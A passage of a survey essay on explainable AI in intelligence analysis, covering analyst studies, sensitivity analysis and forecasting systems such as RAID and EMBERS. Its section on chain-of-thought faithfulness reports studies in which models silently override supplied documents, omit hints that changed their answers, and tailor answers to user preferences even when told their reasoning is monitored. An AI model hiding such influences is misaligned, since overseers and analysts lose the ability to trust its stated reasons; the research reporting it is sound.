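Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, asked six experienced defence intelligence analysts to describe a memorable task from start to finish. Four described keeping a trail from their conclusions back to the original reports. Four also described having colleagues challenge their hypotheses, which helped them find anything they had missed. An analyst given an unexplained score could do neither very well, because the score can't be traced back to reports and gives colleagues little to challenge. However, the sample is small, and the interviews were about the analysts' own work, not their use of AI.

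Hepenstal and colleagues also warn against automating the reading of reports. Analysts learn what is normal in their field by going through routine reports, and they use this knowledge to notice what is odd or missing. If a program extracts the facts into a database, analysts may save time but over time become worse at spotting problems. They may also become worse at judging explanations, because an analyst needs to know something about an army to notice that the program's reason for expecting an attack is a bad one.

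Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, collected real incidents in which people doing intelligence work had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. The tool's explainability and performance stood out as factors in their trust.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a report by the Alan Turing Institute for the British government, is the largest of these studies. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran an exercise about a threat to an election in which 16 senior officials received outputs from an imaginary classifier. All the officials were uneasy about outputs from models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for evidence from sources they could understand. They were more willing to trust AI to detect that something had happened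 than to work out why.

Some of this unease may have come from unfamiliarity. One official admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide, and Hughes and colleagues expect people to demand less assurance as they get used to the technology. The exercise therefore shows what officials wanted in 2023 and 2024, but not whether explanations would have led them to better decisions.

People also need different amounts of detail. The interviewees generally agreed that a finished report usually needs to state only that AI was used, because the analyst has already dealt with the system's limitations. One said that a report has gone wrong if reading it takes any skill. Hughes and colleagues recommend keeping the technical details available for readers who ask. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, an earlier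 Turing Institute study, from 2022, recommended fitting explanations to each person's expertise, since data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies need different ones.

According to Hughes and colleagues, the analyst remains responsible for the assessment and for checking the system's accuracy and error rates. A good test record helps the analyst defend the decision to use the system, but it is less helpful when a commander asks why the analyst expects an attack this week. The analyst can truthfully say that the system is right nine times out of ten, but the commander can't tell from that whether this assessment is one of the errors. Silberzahn (2026), in *Resolving uncertainty with AI, or the scientist illusion of management*, adds that a model can change how people take responsibility, because they are tempted to lean on its recommendation.

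The same questions apply to newer tools, but there is less evidence to answer them. One of the Turing Institute's interviewees pointed out that analysts using language models need accurate citations to verify the information. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are studying systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI tools. They say it is still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty estimates these systems produce, or how the estimates affect trust and reliance.

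### Agreeing on what matters

Even when a system gives reasons, they may not be the ones the analyst needs. CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis*, a 2021 report from a British centre for research on security threats, describes explanation as a way to establish and maintain common ground. The explainer and the listener have to agree on which features of a situation to look at and why they are relevant.

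The report distinguishes three levels of relevance. A cluster is a group of features that usually occur together, such as emptied barracks, fuel movements and blood supplies near the front. A belief explains the cluster, for example that an army moves blood forward when it expects casualties. A policy connects the belief to an action, such as sending an aircraft to look for field hospitals. A program that highlights these three features shows the analyst a cluster. The analyst still has to supply the belief, and may choose a different one than the program's designers did.

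*A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) uses a training exercise for intelligence analysts to illustrate the problem. Several pieces of evidence mention boxes travelling by yacht and van. One describes the contents as machine parts, another as electricals, and a third mentions shoeboxes of white powder. The explainer thinks these are all the same boxes and the harmless descriptions are lies. Pointing to the words "machine parts" won't convince a listener who takes them literally. The explainer has to say why the descriptions are suspicious, and might then suggest a forensic test of the boxes already recovered.

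The listener should also be able to dispute the explanation. In Baber and colleagues' scheme, a listener can question the features, for instance by asking whether the yacht and the van really carried the same boxes. The listener can also question their relevance, by offering another interpretation or asking what would follow if one feature were absent. Baber and colleagues find that most AI tools offer little opportunity for this. A stock-market monitor, for example, shows traders the features that triggered an alert, but traders can't question the beliefs behind it. A loan-assessment tool lists the rules an applicant passed or failed, but it isn't clear whether the user can ask what would happen if the applicant changed something.

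CREST also recommends that explanations include relevant causes. A cause should be plausible, and should either be likely to affect the event directly or account for most of it. If a person caused the event, the explanation should include what that person intended. This is hard for many machine-learning systems because they find correlations rather than causes. Suppose a classifier has learned that heavy radio traffic usually comes before an attack. An analyst may assume that the traffic is a cause and feel reassured when the radios go quiet, although the enemy may have ordered silence to hide the attack.

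Analysts and computers may not agree on the basic features either. Baber and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people managed road traffic with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. The participants often didn't notice that the computer had identified a different motorway ramp from theirs, so they were comparing answers to different questions.

The CREST framework helps show what an explanation leaves out, but analysts can still agree on a false conclusion. If two analysts share a mistaken belief about an enemy, an explanation that fits the belief will seem convincing to both.

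### Could a tested record replace the reasons?

People rely on many things they can't explain, and the philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that this is true of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is still uncertain. These prescriptions are justified because patients who take the drugs do better. Other treatments with appealing theories behind them turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a system is accurate at a specific task can matter more than explaining how it gets its results.

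The argument applies at least as well to intelligence, where theories of enemy behaviour are hardly more reliable than theories of disease. Suppose two programs are tested on the same 1,000 cases. One gives reasons and is right 700 times, and the other gives only a score and is right 900 times. To do as well with the first program, analysts would have to use its reasons to catch 200 of its 300 errors without overruling any of its correct answers. That would be hard, particularly if the reasons are plausible but don't describe how the program reached its conclusion.

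Human experts can't always explain themselves either. Baber and colleagues cite Peter Norvig, then Google's research chief, who remarked that it is ironic to expect explanations from computers when people are poor at giving them. Hughes and colleagues cite decades of research in many fields that found statistical tools improved people's decisions.

Commanders also judge their staff partly by results. CIMSEC's *Trustable AI*, an article on naval intelligence, describes a sailor on watch who lost the trust of the officer in charge of the ship's tactical decisions. The sailor needed nearly half the deployment to win it back, partly by making correct calls, which fits London's argument, but also by answering requests for information.

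The main difficulty with the argument is that a good record needs many comparable cases, and warning analysts rarely have them. Suppose a program has given warning before all ten of the attacks in its test set. A program that misses a quarter of all attacks would still have a reasonable chance of doing this:

$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$$

So a perfect record on ten attacks isn't enough to confidently rule out that a program misses one attack in four. With a program that recognises vehicles in images, engineers can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% after 300 correct answers in a row, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Adding thousands of quiet days to the warning program's record doesn't solve the problem. If there was one attack in ten years, a program that reported "no attack" every day would be right on 99.97% of days and still miss the attack.

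Even a long track record can go out of date. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) cautions that a model built on data from one period may not give relevant outputs later. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data diverged from the training data. Participants in their study also asked how a model could build credibility if it suited only one very specific context and had no record of dependable outputs.

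Conditions change in medicine too, but an enemy, unlike a disease, can deliberately change what a program detects. An enemy who learns that the program tracks blood supplies can move them secretly, or move them every month until the signal is useless. The program's past accuracy is then a poor guide to whether its next warning will be correct. If analysts know that the warning depends on blood supplies, they can at least ask how easily the enemy could fake or hide them.

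The Cuban missile crisis shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. According to Silberzahn, US intelligence had observed Soviet activity in Cuba extensively in 1962, but the CIA was convinced that the Soviet Union would never put missiles there and refused to consider the possibility until almost the last minute. A record of past Soviet behaviour would probably have supported the CIA's view. An explanation that listed "the Soviets would never do this" as an assumption would have given a sceptic something to challenge. But analysts who already believed it might have agreed, and Silberzahn thinks AI is no help against such beliefs.

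The two positions therefore suit different parts of the work. A tested record can justify relying on a program that identifies tanks in photographs without giving reasons. Judgments about what the tanks are there to do will often have no adequate record, so analysts need to see the evidence and assumptions behind each judgment. The explanation may still be wrong, and if analysts can't test the system or check its reasons against the reports, they have good grounds for giving its score little weight.

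## How are explanations made, and do they show the real reasoning?

An explanation is an output of software, so it can be wrong about how the program reached its assessment. The risk of this depends on how the software makes the explanation. Some programs output a record that they kept while they worked. Others repeat the calculation with one report left out. Language models write an account in ordinary prose.

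### Walking back through a naval alert

The naval program that Gadbois describes records the facts that lead to each warning. It splits the earlier alert, about two contacts coming within 200 nautical miles, into eight conditions, four for each contact. It then compares the conditions with its tracks, the running records of ships and aircraft. When a fact about a ship meets a condition, the program stores a pointer, the fact's address in memory. Once every condition has its pointers, the program issues a warning.

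To explain the warning, the program follows the pointers back. For each condition, it prints a paraphrase in English, then the fact that met it. In Gadbois's sample, the first ship's closest approach is 150 miles, with high confidence, and the second ship's is 130 miles, with low confidence. An officer can see from this, but not from the warning alone, that half of the warning depends on a doubtful figure. The program prepares the text as soon as it issues the warning, because some of the facts may no longer be in memory by the time the officer asks.

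Gadbois compares this design with one that explains a conclusion by a separate, more readable path. If the program explains a conclusion by the path it actually used, its builders need only one line of reasoning, and the explanation of a false warning can show where the error occurred. However, that reasoning has to make sense to the user as well as to the programmer, which limits how the program can work. A separate path helps when the real reasoning is too complex or abstract for a typical user, but the builders have to write a second account for every way of reaching a conclusion, and the program still has to record which way it took. The readable account may also be sound when the real reasoning isn't, so an officer who checks it could miss the error.

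Gadbois chose to base explanations on the reasoning path the system actually used. Early versions paraphrased every rule behind a conclusion. Programmers could use this to test the system, but typical users found it too fragmented, and most didn't ask for that much detail. The later version therefore starts with the conditions of the alert, which officers already know because they set them, and gives the deeper reasoning only on request.

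A faithful explanation can still describe a mistake. The program checks that all the facts are in its memory at once, but not that they were true at the same time. Suppose an alert is meant to detect a hostile force of several ships. One hostile ship enters the area and leaves, and much later a ship from a different hostile country arrives. The program may combine the two and issue a warning. Its explanation would accurately describe the program's reasoning, and the officer would have to notice that the times don't match.

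### When the reasoning is arithmetic

A rule either fires or doesn't, so a program can list the ones that fired. Strat and Lowrance (1989), in *Explaining Evidential Analyses*, point out that this doesn't work when a system reasons with numbers. In the earlier border example, every report affects the probability of every hypothesis. A complete trace would contain three starting probabilities, nine likelihoods (900 if there were 300 reports) and some multiplication. It would be faithful, but an analyst couldn't easily tell from it which report put attack at the top.

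Strat and Lowrance's answer was sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the conclusion changes when the evidence changes. They worked at SRI, a Californian research institute. Lowrance and Garvey had already applied SRI's methods for reasoning from evidence to intelligence work in *Automating Argument Construction for Intelligence Analysis* (1987). *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning*, which Xu and Smets wrote in 1995 and which was posted online in 2013, sets out the procedure. The program slightly reduces the credibility of one item of evidence, keeps the rest as they are, and recalculates. It repeats this for each item and picks out those with the largest effects. Xu and Smets showed that, in their version of the mathematics, the program can get an exact answer more simply by leaving out each item in turn.

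They illustrate this with a captain who wants to know how many days late a ship will be. The evidence concerns loading problems, the weather forecast and maintenance. Their system gives each hypothesis two numbers: belief, the weight of evidence that implies it, and plausibility, the weight that doesn't rule it out. For "at most one day late", these are 0.27 and 0.79. Without the forecast, belief falls to about zero and plausibility rises to about 0.95. The forecast therefore reduces the captain's uncertainty by raising belief and lowering plausibility, and reduces it more than the other two items do.

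Applied to the border example, leaving out one report at a time gives these results:

| Reports used | Attack | Exercise | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Without emptied barracks | 68% | 30% | 3% |
| Without fuel moved | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| Without blood supplies moved forward | 18% | 62% | 20% |

Without the report about blood supplies, attack drops from first to last in the ranking, so an analyst with an hour to spare should spend it checking that report. This explanation is faithful because it comes from rerunning the calculation that produced the ranking.

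Leaving out one report at a time can also mislead. Suppose a second, independent source reports the blood supplies, which raises the probability of attack to about 98%. If the program removes either report, attack is still first at 75%, so neither looks decisive. If it removes both, attack is last again. The program would need to test reports in groups to find this, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of reports. The effects of single reports also don't add up to the total. In the table they sum to 87 percentage points, although the probability of attack can fall by at most 75.

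Some programs show only the outcome of such an analysis. *A Target Classification Decision Aid*, a paper posted online in 2013, describes a program called Horizon that measures how much information each item of evidence contributes to the overall conclusion and highlights the most influential items on the screen. A text window can also name the most and least influential items. The highlights are quick to read, but a highlight alone doesn't show whether an item supports the leading hypothesis or counts against it.

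### Reasons behind the rules, and reasons for the alternatives

A trace or a sensitivity analysis shows how the program got from the reports to the conclusion, but not why anyone should accept the knowledge it used. An analyst can learn that the blood supplies were decisive without learning why they are twelve times as likely before an attack as during an exercise.

*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) describes how builders of medical programs encountered this problem. A doctor using MYCIN could type "how" to see the rules behind a conclusion, or "why" to see why the program was asking a question. But the answers dealt with one rule at a time, so it was hard to get a coherent argument from them when many rules were linked. Later programs added two other kinds of explanation.

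One kind of explanation is justification, which gives the reasons behind a rule. In 1983 William Swartout built XPLAIN, a system that generated a program for advising on digitalis, a heart drug. It used a network of medical causes and a set of general principles to break broad goals into specific steps. XPLAIN recorded this process, so it could explain a step by citing the goal and the medical facts behind it. If a warning program built this way treated the forward movement of blood supplies as a warning sign, it could explain that armies move blood forward when they expect casualties. An analyst could then object that this army also does so on exercises.

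The other kind explains strategy, meaning why the program looked into one thing before another. MYCIN's order of questions was implicit in its rules. William Clancey's NEOMYCIN stated its strategy separately, in rules about how to use the other rules, so it could explain that strategy. If a warning program requests an aircraft over a particular valley, it might explain that attack and exercise are the two leading hypotheses, and that a field hospital in the valley would help tell them apart.

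Analysts may also want to know why the program did *not* reach a different conclusion. With Bayes' rule, the answer is easy to calculate. Before any reports, the odds of attack against exercise are 5 to 70, or 1 to 14. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{1}{14} \times 1.5 \times 2.67 \times 12 \approx 3.4$$

The multipliers are for the reports on the barracks, the fuel and the blood supplies, in that order. Unlike the figures in the table, they account for the whole result, and an analyst can see from them that exercise was far ahead as an explanation until the last report. The multipliers depend on which alternative is being compared. Against rotation, the fuel report counts for more, multiplying the odds by 4, and the blood supplies report multiplies them by 30.

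In warning work, the most important question of this kind is why there was no warning. Gadbois's program couldn't answer it, though he noted that the program could in principle follow the conditions forward to the point where the match failed and name the attribute the ship lacked. Without such a feature, an officer can ask why the program raised a false alarm but not why it missed an attack.

*Explaining Agent Behavior* (Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, 2006) describes a system for simulated fighter pilots that can answer some of these questions, such as why the pilot didn't fire a missile. It uses Gadbois's other option, the separate path. One program flies the aircraft, and a second explains what it did, using a log of its behaviour, background facts about air combat and notes on why the designers built it as they did. The pilot program can work undisturbed, and the explainer can be adapted to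 different pilots. However, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer is a step removed from the pilot program's internals. If the log is incomplete or the notes are out of date, the explainer may give a reason that played no part in the pilot program's decision.

### Explaining models that learned from examples

A classifier trained on past cases has no rules to list or likelihoods from experts to justify. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models that are interpretable by design from methods that explain a model after it has been built.

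The simplest interpretable design gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. If heavy radio traffic adds 2 points to the score for attack and an absence of fuel convoys subtracts 3, an analyst can read those numbers directly and see how the model calculated the score.

A large neural network has no such list, so engineers estimate one. Two well-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered versions of a case, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the network near that case. SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution across different combinations of the other features. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as producing a simple model and judging it by how well it predicts the complicated one around a given input. The list of weights is an approximation that may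 fail for cases that differ more from that input. The altered cases may also include some that never occur, such as an armoured division with no fuel.

For photographs, software can highlight the regions that most affected the score, for example by covering one patch at a time and measuring how the score changes. This can reveal that a "tank detector" responds to the snow around the tank. A highlight on the tank itself is weaker evidence that the detector works properly, because the highlight looks the same whether the network is using the shape of the turret or a pattern of shadow that a decoy would share.

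Other tools show similar past cases, such as three earlier build-ups that ended in attacks. If the model makes its prediction by finding the nearest cases and counting their outcomes, those cases are the real reasons for it. If a neural network makes the prediction and a separate search then finds the cases, they are only illustrations, and the analyst should also ask how many similar build-ups did not end in attacks.

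Language-model tools often cite the reports they were given. A citation lets an analyst check whether the report supports the sentence, but it doesn't show that the model got the sentence from the report. The model may have drawn on its training and attached a suitable reference.

A model may also depart from a report it was supposed to follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines the reasoning that models wrote when they had to work from a supplied document, and uses "unfaithful" to mean untrue to that document. A Claude Sonnet model argued for overriding the source in 65% of its reasoning on documents classed as opposing. The figure was 97% on social and safety topics, where the model typically argued that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o more often overrode the source silently, discussing the document's structure in its reasoning without mentioning the change. Either behavior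 would be a problem for an analyst who needs to know exactly what a hostile government's statement contains, though the analyst could at least notice the override when the model argues for it openly.

### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Reasoning models write out their thinking at length before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, reads like a rule trace but has no guaranteed connection to the computation that produces the answer. To check directly whether the text is faithful, researchers would have to compare it with that computation. Nobody can yet read the computation of a large network in full, so researchers use indirect tests.

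In the best-known test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the paper found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length and detail were not evidence of faithfulness.

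Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 70% of these, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. Models disclosed 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 36% of those that referred to the model's own supposed earlier answer. So if an analyst asks a model to update last week's assessment, last week's answer may influence the new one without appearing in the reasons.

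The percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests the gap arose because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge counted acknowledgments more generously. Even on the same transcripts, a different automatic judging procedure raised his overall rate from 70% to 83%. These figures are more useful for comparing models within one study than for deciding how often an analyst should believe an explanation.

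It also matters which text the analyst sees. Using a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment of the influence in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress what they have recognised, but the gap may also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an analyst who reads only the answer would usually miss the influence.

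The hint test resembles an exam more than an analyst's work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to that work in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included signs of what the user would prefer. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, as either a plain summary or raw items such as emails. The models took the preferred side in roughly half of the cases. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the models stated in their reasoning that they had decided to fit the answer to the preference.

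All 15 models stated the preference less often when it arrived through a tool than when the user typed it, even though the wording was identical. The gap between the two channels ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. All 15 also stated the preference less often when they had to infer it from raw material. Suppose a tool retrieves emails in which the commander dismisses the idea of an attack. These results suggest the emails could tilt the ranking towards "exercise", and the stated reasons would be less likely to reveal this than if the analyst had typed the commander's view into the question.

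Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short account of a huge computation has to omit something. They took explanations that had failed the hint test and applied two other tests. One replaces the chain of thought with three dots, and the other trains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning. In both, an explanation passes if the answer changes, since this suggests that the written reasoning contributed to the answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed one of these tests.

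They also let the models try repeatedly. Given 16 attempts, one small model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once. For hints hidden in formatting or data tags, more attempts barely helped, which suggests that lack of space wasn't the only reason for those omissions. The objection is fair as a point about definitions, and the models in the main experiments were small. But an account of the border assessment that discussed barracks and fuel and left out the blood supplies might be merely incomplete and still lead the analyst to check the wrong reports.

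A different approach asks whether an explanation is useful for predicting the model. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models cases such as a patient who might have heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer to a slightly different case, first without the original model's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

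If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the score is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. Actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is some of the best evidence that written explanations contain information about the model that wrote them.

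In the same experiment, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, a car could carry on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, an inconsistency that nobody could have detected from the first explanation alone.

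It isn't clear that larger models will solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input in a way that changed their own answer, and the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But in the hint test, Young found almost no relation between size and faithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend among the leading commercial models.

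Explanations can also be made by looking inside the network. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. An AI agent had to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had deliberately trained a model to hide something. In this study, the descriptions often included both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other.

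Karvonen and colleagues found the right answers for this test by making the edits. One model misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min". After they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the error once in 30 responses. A full investigation included 5 to 15 such experiments and cost one or two dollars.

This is sensitivity analysis again, applied to a model whose reasoning nobody can trace. An analyst's tool could run the ranking 30 times with the report about blood supplies and 30 times without it, then show how often attack came first in each case. The result wouldn't depend on anything the model wrote about itself. But the test would reveal only the influence of items that somebody thought to remove, so it might miss the influence of the commander's emails.

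## How are predictions of future activity made and presented?

A prediction states that something will happen, and a useful one also gives the place, the period and the probability. For example, a warning program might give a 22% chance of an attack on a particular district within seven days. After seven days anyone can check whether the attack happened, which is seldom possible for a judgement about what an enemy intends today.

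The simplest method is to complete a known sequence of events, as the 1983 warning program did with its tagged predictions and the pattern-matching tools of the 1990s did with the missing steps of a pattern. These programs predict dates by adding up the usual gaps between events, so the dates are often imprecise. Suppose an army usually moves blood supplies forward two to four days after fuel, and attacks three to six days after that. Once the fuel has moved, the program predicts an attack in five to ten days. Each further missing step widens the window. The prediction will be wrong if the army is only holding an exercise, which may begin with the same steps.

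### Anticipating an opponent's moves

An enemy who knows the usual sequence can depart from it. A program can instead try to infer what the enemy wants and work out what they would sensibly do to get it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried this for infantry fighting in cities with a system called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making). *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the system's first two experiments.

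RAID estimates each enemy team's mood and goals from its movements. It also looks for feints and searches through moves and countermoves, somewhat as a chess program does, to find the actions that would serve each side best. In these experiments it took about two minutes to predict the next 30 minutes of a battle.

Each commander played the same simulated battle twice, several days apart. RAID supplied the predictions in one game, and a staff of four experienced people supplied them in the other. Five trained wargamers played the enemy without knowing which source the commander was using. The RAID side scored higher in 11 of the 18 pairs of games. In the second experiment, which had nine pairs, the RAID side averaged 75.5 points and the staff side 72.3, on a scale that combined progress in the mission, enemy killed and losses avoided.

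These differences are small. A fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 18 about a quarter of the time, and Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of the gap in points at 81%, below the customary 95%. RAID had a clearer advantage in the predictions themselves. Its errors in locating enemy teams were on average half the size of the staff's, and it identified demoralised teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game it labelled a team on the commander's flank as cowardly. The commander left the flank as it was, and the team never attacked.

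The conditions were generous, though. Both sides knew the position, strength and movement of every unit throughout the game, whereas in warning work finding these things out is much of the job. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, describe the method of later games, in which the commander typically started with accurate observations of about 20% of the enemy force. They argue for scoring such a program against a human staff, because its raw error depends partly on how good the scouts are and how well the enemy hides. If $S$ is the true situation, $S'$ the program's estimate and $S''$ the staff's, the program passes when

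$$P(|S-S'| < |S-S''|) > \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that the testers choose. This is a fair way to compare the two, but a program could pass and still be too inaccurate to use, if the staff did even worse.

In the experiments that Ownby and Kott describe, commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores measure the quality of the advice and provide very little evidence about whether a commander would have spotted bad advice. RAID also predicted the enemy's moves together with the friendly moves it recommended, since each side reacts to the other. A commander who rejects the recommendation may therefore also need a new prediction.

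### Finding warning signs in past data

When nobody knows the usual sequence of events or the opponent's aims, a program can search past data for whatever tended to come before the event it is meant to predict. Rohloff, in *Automated Discovery and Modeling of Sequential Patterns Preceding Events of Interest*, applied this to ethnic and religious violence in 29 countries of the Pacific region, using quarterly measures of conflict and cooperation between political groups. The program turned each measure into trends, such as a long rise followed by a short fall, and looked for patterns that came before at least two outbreaks but did not appear in countries that stayed calm. It found 55 in the data for 1998 to 2004, then predicted an outbreak whenever enough of them matched a country's recent history.

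For 2005 and 2006 the program predicted outbreaks in India, Nepal and Taiwan. Only India's happened, so two of the three warnings were wrong. Rohloff describes this as about one false alarm per 100 country-quarters, which is also correct, since 29 countries over eight quarters make 232 country-quarters. A test with a single outbreak can't establish much about how well the program predicts, especially when it drew its 55 patterns from only six earlier outbreaks.

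Searches of this kind look much better in hindsight. Brost, Carrier and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, tried to correct timing errors in wind power forecasts (*Adverse Event Prediction Using Graph-Augmented Temporal Analysis*, 2018). Their corrections promised significant savings when the program could use the whole data set. When it could use only the data available at the time, the savings shrank and the useful lead time fell sharply. An analyst who hears that a program "would have predicted" a past war should ask whether it was tested using only information available beforehand.

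Statistical forecasting is closely related, but instead of matching patterns it fits an equation that turns facts about a country, such as income, population and recent instability, into a probability. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, took a famous 2003 model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin and checked it against the following decade. The model's purpose was to explain civil wars, not forecast them. There were 40 new conflicts in 1,310 country-years, and the results depended on how high a probability had to be before it counted as a warning:

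| Warn if probability exceeds | Conflicts predicted | False alarms | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 30% | 2 of 40 | 29 | 6% |
| 10% | 15 of 40 | 245 | 6% |
| 5% | 24 of 40 | 495 | 5% |

The test puts the model at a disadvantage, because Ward and colleagues added up each country's risk for every year that passed without a war. Both correct predictions in the top row were for Nigeria, whose cumulative risk rose from 15% in 2000 to 54% in 2004 with no new information about the country. But the trade-off in the table applies to any given model, because a lower threshold catches more conflicts and usually produces more false alarms.

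Ward and colleagues also present a newer model that makes monthly forecasts six months ahead, part of their work for ICEWS, a crisis warning system that DARPA started in 2007. Lockheed Martin, which sells the forecasting tool, says that it combines more than 80 models to forecast five kinds of crisis in 167 countries, with an accuracy above 90%. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) notes that a magazine criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring when the project still covered only Asia. An analyst who sees no warning for a country therefore needs to know whether the system covers it.

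### EMBERS and the protests in Latin America

EMBERS, funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, is probably the best-documented system for forecasting political unrest. It has issued forecasts around the clock since 2012. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports on protests in ten Latin American countries. Each alert predicts the date and city of a protest, which group will protest and why. The system combines several models. One searches news and social media for calls to protest and identifies the date or place meant by phrases such as "next Saturday" or "the square". Others track the volume of protest-related words, follow how calls to action spread on Twitter, or extrapolate from recent protests.

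The developers didn't mark their own work. They sent in forecasts ahead of time, and analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, compiled a monthly list of actual protests from newspapers. The results in month 36 were:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 7 days | 9.76 days |
| Share of alerts that matched a protest | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Share of protests that matched an alert | 0.80 | 0.79 |
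| Quality of the match, out of 4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability score, out of 1 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

These are good results, but the definitions matter. According to an earlier paper, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), the lead time runs from the alert to the day a newspaper reports the protest, so an alert issued on the day of the protest can still have a positive lead time. An alert can match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, unless the scorers also apply an optional limit of 300 kilometres. The quality score then gives up to one point each for date, place, reason and group. An alert that is two days out and names the wrong city in the right state, but gets the rest right, scores

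$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{7}\right) + \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 + 1 \approx 3.4,$$

which is EMBERS's average. That is precise enough to plan a week's travel around, but perhaps not to decide which street to close.

Since these countries have hundreds of protests a month between them, some alerts would match one by luck. The 2014 paper therefore compares EMBERS with a simple model that repeats the rate of the previous three months. EMBERS beat it by about 0.4 quality points, or a full point with the distance limit, but in ordinary months the two performed about equally well. A program that gave every alert a probability of 87%, and was right 87% of the time, would still get a probability score of about 0.89 without distinguishing strong alerts from weak ones. But the 2014 paper also finds that alerts with higher probabilities matched more often, which is better evidence that the probabilities are informative.

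Much of the lead time comes from protests that people organise in public. During Brazil's mass protests of June 2013, about 68% of the alerts came from the model based on calls to protest. EMBERS tracked the movement's later growth but missed its beginning, when a rise in bus fares set it off. Muthiah and colleagues regard such outbreaks as harder to predict than planned events, because the grievance may be well known while the trigger is not. This is discouraging for military warning, since an army that wants surprise will try to keep its timing secret.

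Some of the misses happened because the software failed to recognise dates. In early 2015 the engineers changed the date-reading software and translated its Spanish rules into Portuguese. The translation was poor, and EMBERS failed to predict a huge rise in Brazilian protests that March. In Mexico, protesters had written 1 December as "#1Dmx", which the program didn't recognise as a date. An analyst would have had trouble noticing either fault, because the only symptom was a lack of alerts.

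### Language models as forecasters

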